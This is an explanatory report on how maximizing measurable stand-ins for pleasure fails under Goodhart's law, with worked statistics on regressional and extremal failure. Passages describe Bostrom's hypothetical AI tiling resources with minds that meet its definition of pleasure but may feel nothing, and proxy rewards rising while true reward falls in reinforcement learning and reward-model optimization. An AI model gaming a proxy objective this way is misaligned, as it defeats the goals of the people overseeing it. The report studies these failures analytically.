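# Four Goodhart failures when a proxy for pleasure is maximized

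## What a pleasure proxy is and what it means to maximize one

Felt pleasure is how good an experience feels to the one who has it. It is the upper half of what psychologists call valence, the dimension of experience that runs from unpleasant to pleasant. Hedonistic utilitarians think the best action is the one that produces the greatest balance of pleasure over pain, and many other people would also like there to be more pleasure in the world. No instrument measures another being's pleasure directly, so someone who wants to increase it has to pick something measurable that tends to go along with it, and increase that instead.

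A pleasure proxy is a measurable stand-in for pleasure. It often works well enough when people only use it to observe. When someone tries to maximize it, however, the relation between proxy and pleasure that held in ordinary cases may fail in the cases that maximizing produces. This tendency is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. The researchers David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant have divided it into four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

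Philosophers disagree about whether pleasure essentially has a "feel", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this among the open questions about the nature of pleasure. This report treats the feel as the goal, whatever else pleasure may involve.

### Hedonium

The limiting case of the plan to maximize pleasure is hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible from the resources available. The entry *Hedonium* on the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site, traces the word to a 2012 essay in which Carl Shulman asked how much pleasure hardware could produce per joule, or per computation, if someone optimized it for nothing else. In a reply to that essay, Knutsson (2017) points out that such hardware need not produce very intense pleasure, because a hedonistic utilitarian wants the largest sum, and many mild pleasures might add up to more.

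In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) imagines an AI whose final goal is hedonism. It runs digital minds in states of euphoria, then looks for ways to use fewer resources on each one. It might simulate only the reward circuitry and leave out memory, perception, executive function and language. It might also skip the lower-level neuronal processes, replace commonly repeated computations with a lookup table, or have many minds share most of their machinery. Each of these changes would free resources for more pleasure, provided that the simplified minds still feel any.

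Bostrom's AI takes the shortcuts that do no damage to pleasure "according to its definition of pleasure", and that definition is itself a proxy. If enjoyment turns out to need some form of memory and the definition leaves memory out, the AI would fill its share of the universe with machinery that meets the definition but enjoys nothing, and no measurement made inside the project would reveal the mistake.

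Some people want hedonium built. The essay *Hedonium is AI alignment* argues that we should aim for the densest possible packing of positive valence. It defines valence by preference, assigning numbers to moments of life according to which ones a person would rather live again. One could at least try this procedure on a human, but it is much less clear how to put the question to a device whose memory and language have been removed to save resources, as Bostrom describes.

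### Four families of proxy

The best-studied candidates come from neuroscience and consist of activity or chemistry in a particular brain circuit. Buchel, Miedl and Sprenger (2018), in *Hedonic processing in humans is mediated by an opioidergic mechanism*, gave volunteers naloxone, a drug that blocks opioid receptors, and scanned their brains while they looked at erotic pictures or at symbols of reward such as money. The drug reduced the pleasure of the erotic pictures more than that of the symbols. It also reduced activity in several regions, including the ventral striatum and the amygdala, when the reward arrived but not while the volunteers were anticipating it. So opioid signalling in this network looks like a reasonable proxy. *Can they Feel?*, a review of the capacity for pleasure and pain in patients with cognitive motor dissociation (awareness that the patient cannot express through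 movement), separates areas that cause pleasure from areas that only code it. Activity in a coding area rises and falls with pleasure, but nobody has conclusively shown that it is necessary or sufficient for pleasure. Maximizing that activity might therefore fail to increase pleasure, even if the activity is normally a good measure of it. Dopamine is the standard cautionary case, because it tracks how much someone wants a reward better than how much they enjoy it.

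Another family would use a structural property of the whole brain state. The symmetry theory of valence, for example, is the conjecture that an experience is pleasant to the degree that the mathematical object describing it is symmetrical. If someone found the right property, it would have the advantage of applying to any conscious system, with or without an amygdala.

Some proxies are quantities that a system computes, or that a researcher computes from its behaviour. One example from the study of learning is reward prediction error, the reward received minus the reward expected. Another is a fitted utility. The review *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) describes how Ren and colleagues collected preferences from 56 AI models over conversations, images and audio clips, then fitted utility functions to the choices to estimate what they call experienced utility. Ren and colleagues stay agnostic about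 conscious experience and write of "functional" pleasure and pain. The general term is functional valence, a state that plays the causal role of pleasure or displeasure, whether or not anyone feels it. Functional valence is therefore also a proxy when the goal is felt pleasure.

The last and most ordinary family of proxies consists of reports and behaviour. People can rate their enjoyment on a scale. Rats cannot, so researchers watch how they react to a sweet taste. *Reconceptualizing anhedonia*, a review of the brain's pleasure networks, treats these reactions as expressions of "liking", the neuroscientist Kent Berridge's term for the hedonic impact of a reward, as opposed to "wanting", the motivational pull towards it. Researchers can collect both reports and behaviour from language models. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) compared the preferences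 that models stated with the ones they showed when navigating a virtual environment and choosing topics of conversation. The two correlated reliably, though more so in some models and conditions than in others, and Tagliabue and Dung say they are uncertain whether they measured welfare.

These families are less independent than they look, because researchers usually test whether a brain measure tracks pleasure in humans by comparing it with what people say. *Pleasurable music activates cerebral µ-opioid receptors*, for instance, used listeners' running pleasure ratings to find the brain activity that goes with enjoying music. The match between brain measures and ratings can be loose. *Omissions of threat trigger subjective relief and prediction error-like signaling* reports a model that uses activity across the whole brain to predict how pleasant people found the relief when a threat failed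 to arrive. Its predictions correlated with the ratings at $r = 0.28$, so they accounted for about 8 percent of the variation in the ratings. Nobody has a way to compute how much of the variation in the feeling itself they captured.

Some researchers already want to turn measures of this kind into targets. In *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026) propose that developers directly shape the welfare-like states of language models in post-training, the stage that adjusts a model's behaviour after its main training on text. They propose this for safety, because such states influence what the models do. The proposal does not depend on the models feeling anything, but it would still put optimization pressure on a quantity that others might interpret as pleasure.

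### Goodhart's sentence and the notation

Goodhart's law comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to use the money supply as a guide for controlling inflation, and each tended to choose the monetary aggregate that had shown the most stable relationship with nominal incomes. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the aggregates the banks had chosen. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart recalls responding at a conference in Sydney with a line meant as a throwaway, based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) repeats it as "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". Goodhart used "pressure" to mean the attempt to use the regularity for control.

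Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, made this more precise, while conceding that their categories do not match what Goodhart originally discussed. They start with a system that can be in any of a set of states $S$. The goal $G$ assigns a real number $G(s)$ to each state $s$, and so does the measure $M$. The optimizer (they call it the regulator) cannot act on $G$, so it picks a threshold $c$ and admits only the states in

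$$A = \{\, s \in S : M(s) \geq c \,\}.$$

A Goodhart effect occurs when optimization causes the statistical relation between $M$ and $G$ to collapse.

For pleasure, a builder might produce a million candidate minds, attach a meter to each, and keep those with the highest readings. Each mind is a state $s$, $G(s)$ is how good it feels to be that mind, and $M(s)$ is its meter reading. The builder discards any mind whose reading is below the cut-off $c$.

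The notation treats $G$ as a number, which Knutsson would not readily accept. One of the main proposed units of pleasure is the just noticeable difference, the smallest change that a subject can detect. This unit is imprecise even in humans, and Knutsson doubts that anyone knows what it would mean for optimized hardware. A machine built to accumulate just noticeable differences might seem to an observer to exploit the unit, reaching an enormous score with no more pleasure than a person has. If that worry is right, a builder may be unable to say, even in principle, what the meter should read. The four failures do not depend on this worry, because they arise even when $G$ is a well-defined number that the builder cannot observe.

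### Selection, intervention and optimization strength

The builder can raise the readings by selection, which means picking among existing minds, or by intervention, which means changing a mind to raise its reading. According to Manheim and Garrabrant, the regressional and extremal failures need only selection, whereas the causal failure needs intervention. This suggests a check. If high readings go with high pleasure among the minds the builder finds, but not among the minds the builder has changed, the changes caused the mismatch.

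Optimization strength is how far the search pushes the proxy beyond ordinary values. The simplest way to count it is by the number of candidates compared or search steps taken. A more general way uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. If a fraction $q$ of candidates passes the threshold, each one that passes becomes $1/q$ times as probable as before, and the divergence is

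$$K = \ln(1/q).$$

A builder who keeps the top thousand of a million candidates has $q = 0.001$ and $K \approx 6.9$. If the builder keeps only the best of $n$ candidates, the formula becomes $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, which is about 12.8 when $n$ is a million.

Divergence is a useful measure because it also covers optimizers that change a system step by step, since one can compare the system's outputs before and after. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) applied it to language models optimized by picking the best of $n$ answers and by reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning needed more divergence than best-of-$n$ selection to achieve the same improvement, and it also reached a higher divergence before the improvement began to reverse.

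The strength of selection, $K$, also limits how much pleasure it can add. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model reward optimization as choosing among independent draws from a normal distribution. They prove that the average gain in the true goal then cannot exceed $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the goal among the candidates. This limit holds however good the proxy is. If pleasure is normally distributed among the builder's minds, keeping the best of a million gains at most about 5.1 standard deviations. A flawless meter would gain about 4.9 on average, compared with 3.2 for the best of a thousand and 6.1 for the best of a billion. Selecting among ordinary minds is therefore a slow way to approach hedonium, and to reach it a builder would have to breed from the winners over many rounds or start redesigning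 the minds.

### The four failures in the builder's workshop

In regressional failure, the meter errs a little on every mind. A mind that ranks near the top of a million probably got there partly because the meter overestimated it, so its pleasure is lower than its reading. In extremal failure, the top minds are unlike any on which someone checked the meter against pleasure, and the old relation no longer holds for them. In causal failure, the builder adjusts minds and finds a change that raises the reading without raising pleasure. If the meter reads reward prediction error, for example, erasing a mind's expectations so that every reward is a surprise might do this. In adversarial failure, the builder pays outside suppliers for minds with high readings, and the suppliers learn to make minds that score well but feel little pleasure.

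Manheim and Garrabrant note that the failures often occur together. For example, the builder's suppliers could exploit a region where the meter was already unreliable, which would make the failure both adversarial and extremal.

### Two gaps

In all four failures, the proxy diverges from felt pleasure. Felt pleasure may also differ from what makes a life good. Hedonists about well-being deny this because, as Pummer (2017) describes their view, pleasure is the only thing that is good for individuals in itself. Most pluralists agree that pleasure is good in itself but think other things are too. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, also discuss a third view, that well-being consists in getting what one desires. A pluralist could object to hedonium even if all of it were blissful and its builder could measure pleasure perfectly, because the objection is to the choice of goal.

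## Regressional failure: choosing the highest reading also chooses error

Suppose the builder's meter has no systematic bias, so that over all the minds with a given level of pleasure, its readings average out to that level. Manheim and Garrabrant write the reading as the goal plus noise,

$$M = G + X,$$

where $X$ is an error that has nothing to do with $G$. They call the resulting failure the simplest of the four and also the most fundamental, because every inexact measure produces it.

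### How much of a high reading is pleasure

Let $G$ and $X$ both follow normal distributions, and put the zero of each scale at its average. When the builder sees a reading $m$, it could consist of any amount of pleasure $g$ and an error of $m - g$. The probability of each split is proportional to

$$\exp\left(-\frac{g^2}{2\,\mathrm{var}(G)} - \frac{(m-g)^2}{2\,\mathrm{var}(X)}\right).$$

A normal distribution falls off so quickly that a split with nearly everything in one term is improbable. The likeliest split shares the reading out in proportion to the two variances, and because the curve is symmetrical about that point, the likeliest split is also the average one:

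$$E[G \mid M = m] = \frac{\mathrm{var}(G)}{\mathrm{var}(G)+\mathrm{var}(X)}\; m.$$

The formula is simpler if we measure pleasure and readings each in their own standard deviations. The fraction above is the square of the correlation $\rho$ between $M$ and $G$. If a mind's reading is $z$ standard deviations above average, its expected pleasure is $\rho z$ standard deviations above average.

A correlation of 0.5 between reading and pleasure would be respectable for a psychological measure. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives methods for finding how high the largest of $n$ normal draws tends to be. The highest reading among 100 candidates is about 2.5 standard deviations above average, among 10,000 about 3.9, and among a million about 4.9. Expected pleasure is half of each, or 1.25, 1.9 and 2.4. The shortfall grows from 1.25 standard deviations to 2.4, but expected pleasure grows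 too, so a builder with this meter should still compare as many minds as the budget allows and take the one with the highest reading.

The loss is worse if the meter reads in units of pleasure and the builder assumes its readings are accurate. A correlation of 0.5 means that the error has three times the variance of the pleasure, so on average three quarters of a reading's excess over the mean is error. If one unit is a standard deviation of pleasure, the highest of a million readings is about 9.7 units above the mean, while the actual pleasure is about 2.4 units above it.

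These are averages, and a single winner's pleasure typically varies around them by nearly 0.9 standard deviations. The mind with the highest reading out of 100 has about an 8 percent chance of being less happy than an average mind, and the chance falls to about 0.3 percent for the highest out of a million.

### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts found the same shortfall in business forecasts. In *The optimizer's curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) showed that someone who chooses the option with the highest estimated value, and takes that estimate at face value, should expect disappointment even if every estimate is unbiased. If three options have equal value and the estimates err with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will be too high by 0.85 on average. With 30 options, it will be too high by about 2, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

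Unbiased estimates lead to a biased choice because "unbiased" describes the average reading among minds with a given pleasure, whereas the builder needs the average pleasure among minds with a given reading. The builder looks only at high readings, which come disproportionately from minds whose pleasure the meter overestimated.

The curse weakens as the options' true values move further apart. In a correction, Smith and Winkler (2007) give results for three evenly spaced options. When the spacing is one standard deviation of the error, the expected disappointment is 0.54 and the chooser picks the best option 73 percent of the time. (The original paper gave the disappointment as 0.22 because of a simulation error.) When the spacing is three standard deviations, the disappointment falls to 0.07 and the choice is right 98 percent of the time. A noisy meter is therefore unlikely to mislead a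 builder who is comparing a contented mind with a tortured one, but it becomes a problem when the builder ranks many minds that all look excellent.

### Why the top scorer is rarely the happiest

With a correlation of 0.5, about 7,500 of the million minds have more pleasure than we should expect of the mind with the highest reading. The chance that this mind is also the happiest is well below 1 percent. People call this mismatch at the extremes "the tails come apart". *Why the tails come apart* (2015) gives everyday examples, such as the players with the fastest recorded tennis serves, who are good at tennis but are not the best players of their time.

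According to the essay, the happiest mind can fall below the top readings even when extreme readings have no hidden drawback, because many more minds have readings just below the top. Such drawbacks are common, as when great height makes a basketball player less agile, but they aren't necessary. Among a million minds, about 32 have readings above 4 standard deviations and about 1,350 have readings above 3. A typical mind in the smaller group has more pleasure than a typical mind in the larger one. But the larger group has over forty times as many chances to include a mind that is much happier than its reading suggests, so the happiest mind is more likely to have a reading below 4 standard deviations.

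A better meter helps less than one might hope. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* reports simulations in which two scales must have a correlation of about 0.78 for the same candidate to have an even chance of ranking first on both among 10 candidates, and about 0.91 among 100. For any imperfect correlation, that chance falls towards zero as the number of candidates grows.

This error arguably doesn't matter very much if the builder only wants a lot of pleasure. The design with the highest reading is still the best bet, since nobody can tell which of the runners-up is happier. But having the highest reading out of a million doesn't show that a design is the happiest possible.

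### One false reading in 10,000

Everything so far depends on the error being normally distributed. Now suppose the same meter has a rare fault. For one in 10,000 candidates, it gives a reading 10 standard deviations above the mean, whatever the mind feels. For the rest, it works as before, with a correlation of 0.5.

No genuine reading in a million gets anywhere near 10. If even one candidate triggers the fault, that candidate wins, and its expected pleasure is average, which is zero on this scale. If no candidate triggers it, the winner has half the standard deviations of its reading, as before. Writing $e_n$ for the expected highest of $n$ genuine readings, the winner's expected pleasure is

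$$(1 - 0.0001)^n \times 0.5\, e_n.$$

| Candidates | Highest genuine reading | Expected pleasure without the fault | Chance of a false reading | Expected pleasure with the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 1% | 1.24 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1.62 | 10% | 1.47 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 1.93 | 63% | 0.71 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 2.43 | nearly 100% | 0.00 |

The builder does best by stopping at roughly 900 candidates. The candidate with the highest reading out of 10,000 is a worse choice than the one with the highest reading out of 100, and a builder who compares a million does about as well as one who picks a mind at random.

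The fault would be hard to detect in advance. It lowers the overall correlation between reading and pleasure only from 0.500 to about 0.498, and a trial on 1,000 minds has a 90 percent chance of containing no false readings. So a meter could pass a large, careful validation study, and the search would still select a false reading.

### Heavy-tailed error

The fault is a crude example of an error with heavier tails than the goal. A tail is the part of a distribution far from its centre, and a heavier tail thins out more slowly. Of the normal draws that exceed 4 standard deviations, fewer than 1 percent also exceed 5. If instead the chance of exceeding $x$ falls as $1/x^3$, then 51 percent of the draws that exceed 4 also exceed 5. Once an error of this second kind is large, a larger one is not much less likely.

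Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved what this does to selection. Suppose that $G$ and $X$ are independent, that $G$ has a finite average, and that $X$ is subexponential. The last condition means that when the sum of two independent errors is enormous, one of them is almost certainly responsible on its own. (Formally, as the level rises, the sum becomes twice as likely to exceed it as a single error is.) Suppose also that the tail of $G$ is lighter than the tail of $X$ by somewhat more than a factor of $t$, that is, $t^p \Pr(G>t)/\Pr(X>t) \to 0$ for some $p > 1$. Then

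$$\lim_{t\to\infty} E[G \mid M \geq t] = E[G].$$

In the limit of extreme selection, the chosen minds are no happier than average. But if the error is light-tailed and independent of pleasure, and pleasure has no upper limit, their expected pleasure rises without bound as the threshold rises.

The blog post behind the paper, *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, explains the difference through the most likely way to get a very high reading. If both terms are normally distributed, the reading most likely combines some pleasure with some error. If the tails are heavy, almost all of it most likely comes from one term, whichever has the heavier tail. In the post's example, the goal rises with a little selection and then falls back, as in the table.

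Beyond some level, then, a higher reading is bad news for someone reading the meter. *Too Much Good News is Bad News* (Cunningham, 2024) gives the example of a website experiment with a 1 percent margin of error. An effect of 2 percent is persuasive, but an effect of 50 percent probably means somebody set up the experiment wrongly.

The independence assumption matters as much as the tails do. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which pleasure is normal and the meter is exact for any mind more than one standard deviation from average, but has a normal error with a standard deviation of 2 for the minds in between. This meter is unbiased at every level of pleasure, and its errors are light-tailed. Yet a reading of 6 almost certainly comes from a middling mind with a large error, since a genuine 6 occurs once in a billion. However high the builder sets the threshold, expected pleasure never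 rises above one standard deviation. (The paper gives the limit as 0. It is in fact 1, because the happiest of the middling minds need the least luck to reach a very high reading.)

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure too far is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* points out that selecting for high readings cannot do worse than picking at random as long as the error is independent of pleasure. If the error depends on pleasure, selection can do worse than random, even with an unbiased meter. For example, if the meter were most erratic on miserable minds, the highest readings could come mainly from them.

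### What counts as error in a pleasure reading

Whether this threatens a real pleasure proxy depends on what $X$ contains. The three components of $X$ probably have different tails.

Instrument noise is the most familiar source of error. When it is the sum of many small, unrelated disturbances, it should be close to normally distributed, and averaging repeated readings reduces it. Cunningham notes that the sampling noise in an experiment is roughly normal but that implementation errors have much fatter tails. Mistakes in using the instrument, such as a loose electrode or a mislabelled file, are implementation errors. Extreme errors are also common in the physical sciences, where repeated measurements of the same quantity disagree by five standard deviations up to 100,000 times as often as they would if the errors were normally distributed.

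Differences between individuals also cause error. Two people may enjoy a meal equally and rate it 6 and 9, and *The Measurement of Pleasure and Pain* states in its abstract that older psychophysical methods fail to provide valid comparisons of pleasure across people. A scale that stops at 10 limits this error, but a brain measure has no such ceiling. If several factors multiply together to determine how strongly a given pleasure drives each person's signal, the error has something like a lognormal distribution, which is subexponential. The error also grows with the pleasure being measured, so the two are not independent.

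The builder should worry most about error from circuit activity unrelated to feeling. A region that codes pleasure may also respond to novelty, effort or "wanting", and within the ordinary range these responses may just add some noise. But neural activity comes in bursts, a few of them very large, and a mind with a runaway circuit could produce an enormous signal without the enjoyment. Nobody knows how often that happens among candidate minds. Averaging repeated readings would not help, because the circuit really is that active.

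There is some direct evidence about proxies that a program computes. Kwa and colleagues examined reward models, networks trained to score a language model's answers as a human judge would. They used two such models to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and one of the two to score 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. Most of the scores looked roughly normally distributed, though one model's scores for random sequences were ambiguous. The team also searched for inputs with extreme scores and found no scores large enough to matter. These results are somewhat reassuring, but a fault that occurs once in a million sequences would probably not show up in 16,000 samples, and the search covered a tiny fraction of the possible inputs.

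Pleasure may also have a heavy tail, which would help the builder. *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis*, by Gómez-Emilsson and Percy, proposes that the most intense human experiences are far more intense than common rating scales allow. If the happiest minds are ten standard deviations above average, normally distributed error hardly affects which mind is chosen. A commenter on *How much do you believe your results* makes a similar argument about charities. The theorem of Kwa and colleagues, with the goal and the error exchanged, implies that if pleasure has a sufficiently heavier tail than the error, nearly all the gain from extreme selection is real pleasure. If the two tails are alike, the highest reading is about equally likely to come from extreme pleasure or extreme error. The builder therefore needs to know which tail is heavier, and would have to learn it from extreme cases, which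 are rare in any checked sample.

### Shrinkage, and the number it needs

The standard remedy for the optimizer's curse is shrinkage, which pulls each estimate towards the average before comparing it with anything. Smith and Winkler do this with Bayes' rule. They combine a prior distribution for the true values with a description of how accurate the estimates are, then rank the options by the resulting expected values. When $G$ and $X$ are normally distributed, this gives the regression formula again, which multiplies the reading's distance from the average by $\mathrm{var}(G)/(\mathrm{var}(G)+\mathrm{var}(X))$.

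If the meter is equally reliable on every mind, shrinkage corrects the forecast without changing the ranking, so it matters only when the builder is deciding whether the winner is worth its cost. The ranking can change when reliability varies. Suppose mind A reads 3 units above average on a meter whose factor is 0.5, and mind B reads 5 units above average on a meter whose factor is 0.25. The builder should prefer A, because its expected pleasure is 1.5 units above average and B's is 1.25. The forum discussion *The optimizer's curse and wrong way reductions* cites a 2012 paper by Denrell and Liu on this pattern, in which an extreme score is mostly a sign of an unreliable measurement. The problem would be acute when comparing living brains with artificial minds, because a meter developed on people who can describe their feelings is presumably much less reliable on a device that cannot.

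Shrinkage works well where the analyst can estimate the error. Companies that test website changes on millions of users can work out the sampling error from the data, and Mudd and colleagues (2025) propose a method that uses it to shrink the estimated effect of each change. The charity evaluator GiveWell multiplies its estimate for deworming programmes by 0.13 to allow for the chance that the key result would not replicate. That figure is partly a judgement, but someone could in principle rerun the trial to test the result.

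For pleasure, the factor is the square of the correlation between the reading and the feeling, and nobody has measured that correlation. The whole-brain model of relief made predictions that correlated with people's ratings at 0.28. If the predictions and the ratings each reflect the feeling plus an independent error, then 0.28 is the product of two unknown correlations, one between prediction and feeling and one between rating and feeling. If ratings correlate with feeling at 0.9, predictions correlate with it at 0.31, and the mind with the highest prediction out of a million has an expected pleasure 1.5 standard deviations above average. If ratings correlate with feeling at only 0.5, predictions correlate with it at 0.56, and the expected pleasure is 2.7 standard deviations above average. But the errors may not be independent. What a volunteer expects to feel could influence both the brain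 activity and the rating, and then the correlation between prediction and feeling could be lower than 0.28, or even zero.

The builder can guess the correlation. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* objects that the corrected figures still rest on earlier estimates of value and reliability, so at worst the procedure hides old mistakes. This seems right, but a rough guess is still better than taking readings at face value, which implicitly assumes a correlation of 1.

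Heavy-tailed errors need a different correction. A builder who knew about the false readings of 10 would ignore them, but one who only suspected such a fault could cap the meter, treating all readings above 3 as equal and choosing among them at random. In a million candidates there would be about 1,350 genuine readings above the cap and 100 false ones, and the expected pleasure of the chosen candidate would be about 1.5 standard deviations instead of zero. Kwa and colleagues discuss such caps and warn that they do harm when the goal itself is heavy-tailed. If Gómez-Emilsson and Percy are right that pleasure is heavy-tailed, the cap would make the builder indifferent between a pleasant mind and an ecstatic one.

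### Whether this is Goodhart's law at all

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* argues that this should not be called a Goodhart failure. In the normal case, the meter keeps working under optimization pressure, since each further standard deviation of reading still brings half a standard deviation of pleasure, however high the reading. The post argues that calling this a failure only restates the fact that people who cannot measure something perfectly cannot optimize it perfectly. It would reserve the name for losses beyond that irreducible error.

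Manheim replied beneath the post, mostly by pointing to the paper with Garrabrant, which connects the regressional case more explicitly with "tails coming apart". The paper's definition requires the statistical relation between measure and goal to collapse. Whether it does when both are normally distributed depends on which relation is meant. The slope stays the same, but among the top 1 percent of readings the correlation drops from 0.5 to about 0.18, so the meter becomes a poor guide to which of those candidates is better. The post mentions this kind of drop but expresses doubt that the taxonomy was referring to it.

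The objection seems fair for normal errors, where a builder loses some pleasure but never has a reason to stop searching. It is much weaker for heavy-tailed errors. With these, pleasure levels off and then falls as selection increases, so further selection destroys gains that milder selection had made. That is a collapse under pressure, and it happens even when the meter works the same way in every mind. A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* doubts that real proxies are so uniform, and expects most of the trouble to come from unfamiliar domains, where the measure and the goal may be unconnected.

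## Extremal failure: the proxy is pushed outside the range where it tracked pleasure

An observer would seldom notice extremal failure, because the unfamiliar minds on which the meter is wrong are rare, but an optimizer searches for them. Manheim and Garrabrant divide this failure into model insufficiency and change of regime.

In model insufficiency, the builder's formula leaves out terms that are small in the range where someone checked it and large beyond that range. Suppose pleasure really depends on some brain signal $x$ as

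$$G = x - 0.02x^3,$$

and researchers have only ever seen signals between 0 and 1.5. Within that range the straight line $G = x$ is never wrong by more than 5 percent, and a little noise would hide the cubic term completely. A builder who trusts the line will keep raising the signal. Pleasure stops rising when the signal reaches about 4.1, is back to zero at 7.1, and is negative after that.

In a change of regime, the formula is correct wherever people have checked it, but a different one applies beyond some point $a$:

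$$G = \begin{cases} M + u & \text{if } M \leq a \\ M + v & \text{if } M > a. \end{cases}$$

Manheim and Garrabrant's examples involve wind, whose speed depends on height in one way near the ground and in another above the atmospheric boundary layer. The change can also be in the instrument, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. Better statistics could in principle detect a missing cubic term, which is faintly present in the ordinary data, but they could not reveal a regime that begins outside the range of those data.

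### When the possible minds run out

A correlation can also fail because the possible states are limited. In one of Garrabrant's examples, the proxy and the goal are correlated normal variables, but no state can lie outside a circle. Let the correlation be 0.8 and the radius 5, with both axes in standard deviations from the average. For a pleasure meter, the circle might represent a fixed energy supply that a mind has to divide between whatever drives the meter and whatever else pleasure needs.

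Along the trend, pleasure is 0.8 times the reading $M$. The trend meets the circle where $M^2 + (0.8M)^2 = 25$, at a reading of about 3.9 and a pleasure of about 3.1. Beyond that point, a mind with reading $M$ can have a pleasure of at most $\sqrt{25 - M^2}$.

| Reading | Pleasure predicted by the trend | Most pleasure possible |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.6 | 4.6 |
| 3.9 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| 4.5 | 3.6 | 2.2 |
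| 4.9 | 3.9 | 1.0 |
| 5.0 | 4.0 | 0 |

The only possible mind with a reading of 5 has average pleasure. A validation study would not reveal this, because the circle rules out only about one in 5,000 of the minds that would otherwise exist, and the correlation in any ordinary sample is still 0.8. A builder who sampled minds at random would be unlikely to run into the problem either, since only about one in 135 million has a reading above 4.5, but a builder who designs minds for the highest reading can reach 5 directly.

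*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar mechanism in programs that learn from numerical rewards. The strategies open to such a program correspond to the points of a solid with flat faces, and each reward function corresponds to a direction. If the directions of the proxy reward and the true reward are less than 90 degrees apart, a program that starts inside the solid and moves in the proxy's direction at first gains on both. When it reaches a face, it has to move along it, and the true reward may then fall while the proxy still rises. The true reward fell in this way in 19.3 percent of the experiments, which used small simulated environments and many pairs of rewards.

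### A formula for momentary happiness

Researchers have already published formulas for happiness that someone could try to maximize. For the best known, Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, scanned 26 people while they made 150 choices between a certain amount of money and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. After every two or three choices, the participants moved a slider to show how happy they were at that moment. The team fitted their answers with

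$$\text{Happiness}(t) = w_0 + w_1\sum_{j=1}^{t}\gamma^{t-j}CR_j + w_2\sum_{j=1}^{t}\gamma^{t-j}EV_j + w_3\sum_{j=1}^{t}\gamma^{t-j}RPE_j.$$

Here $CR_j$ is the certain reward, if the person took it on trial $j$. If the person gambled instead, $EV_j$ is the gamble's average value and $RPE_j$ is the reward prediction error, the outcome minus that average. The forgetting factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes older trials count for less.

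The equation accounted for 47 percent of the variation in a typical person's ratings. The forgetting factor averaged 0.61, so a pound won five trials ago had about 8 percent of the effect of a pound won just now. Participants started with £20 and ended with £28.51 on average, but were no happier at the end. The same terms mattered among 18,420 people who played a smartphone version, and a preregistered replication, *Testing a computational model of subjective well-being* (2021), mostly confirmed the results. By the standards of psychology, the equation is a well-tested proxy, at least for reported happiness.

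In a later experiment, Blain and Rutledge (2020), in *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, had 75 people bet on races between two cars. Players could see each car's prize, which was random, but had to learn from experience which car was more likely to win. Their happiness ratings followed the probability prediction error, which is the outcome (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) minus the estimated chance of winning. A model with this error fitted the ratings better than one with the reward prediction error, which also depends on the size of the prize. The model with the estimated chance of winning added as a separate term explained 58 percent of the variation in ratings when the better car stayed the same and 62 percent when it kept changing.

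Other studies found further terms. Rutledge, de Berker and colleagues (2016), in *The social contingency of momentary subjective well-being*, found that a partner's rewards affect happiness, and that unequal outcomes lower it even for the person who comes out ahead. Dercon, Huys and colleagues (2025), in *Common psychiatric treatments alter affective dynamics*, needed a term for elapsed task time to fit the ratings of 935 people. The original experiment could not have revealed most of these terms, because its participants had no partner and nothing to learn. This is a small-scale case of model insufficiency that appeared after modest changes to a gambling game.

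### What would maximize the formula

Maximizing formulas that fit ordinary data about equally well can require very different actions. *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Daswani and Leike, 2015) compared three formulas on the data from the smartphone game. The paper's own formula, based only on prediction errors, correlated with players' ratings at 0.56 on average. The equation of Rutledge and colleagues reached 0.60, and a formula that simply adds up recent rewards reached 0.59. The data could not distinguish the formulas because players' expected winnings were close to zero, which made prediction errors nearly the same as rewards. But a builder maximizing the sum of rewards would hand out as much as possible, whereas a builder maximizing prediction errors could do just as well by making people expect the worst.

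Daswani and Leike report the weights in the equation of Rutledge and colleagues as 0.35 for expected value and 0.8 for prediction error, with happiness in standard deviations of a person's ratings. A gamble that pays $R$ therefore adds

$$0.35\,EV + 0.8\,(R - EV) = 0.8R - 0.45\,EV.$$

When someone wins 1 every time and has come to expect it, each win adds 0.35 standard deviations to predicted happiness. If the builder resets the person's expectation to zero before every reward, each win adds 0.8. With a forgetting factor of 0.61, predicted happiness after many trials levels off at about 2.1 standard deviations above baseline with the resets, compared with 0.9 without them. The builder can also push the expectation below zero. A coin toss that either wins 1 or loses 201 has an expected value of $-100$, and winning it adds 45.8 standard deviations.

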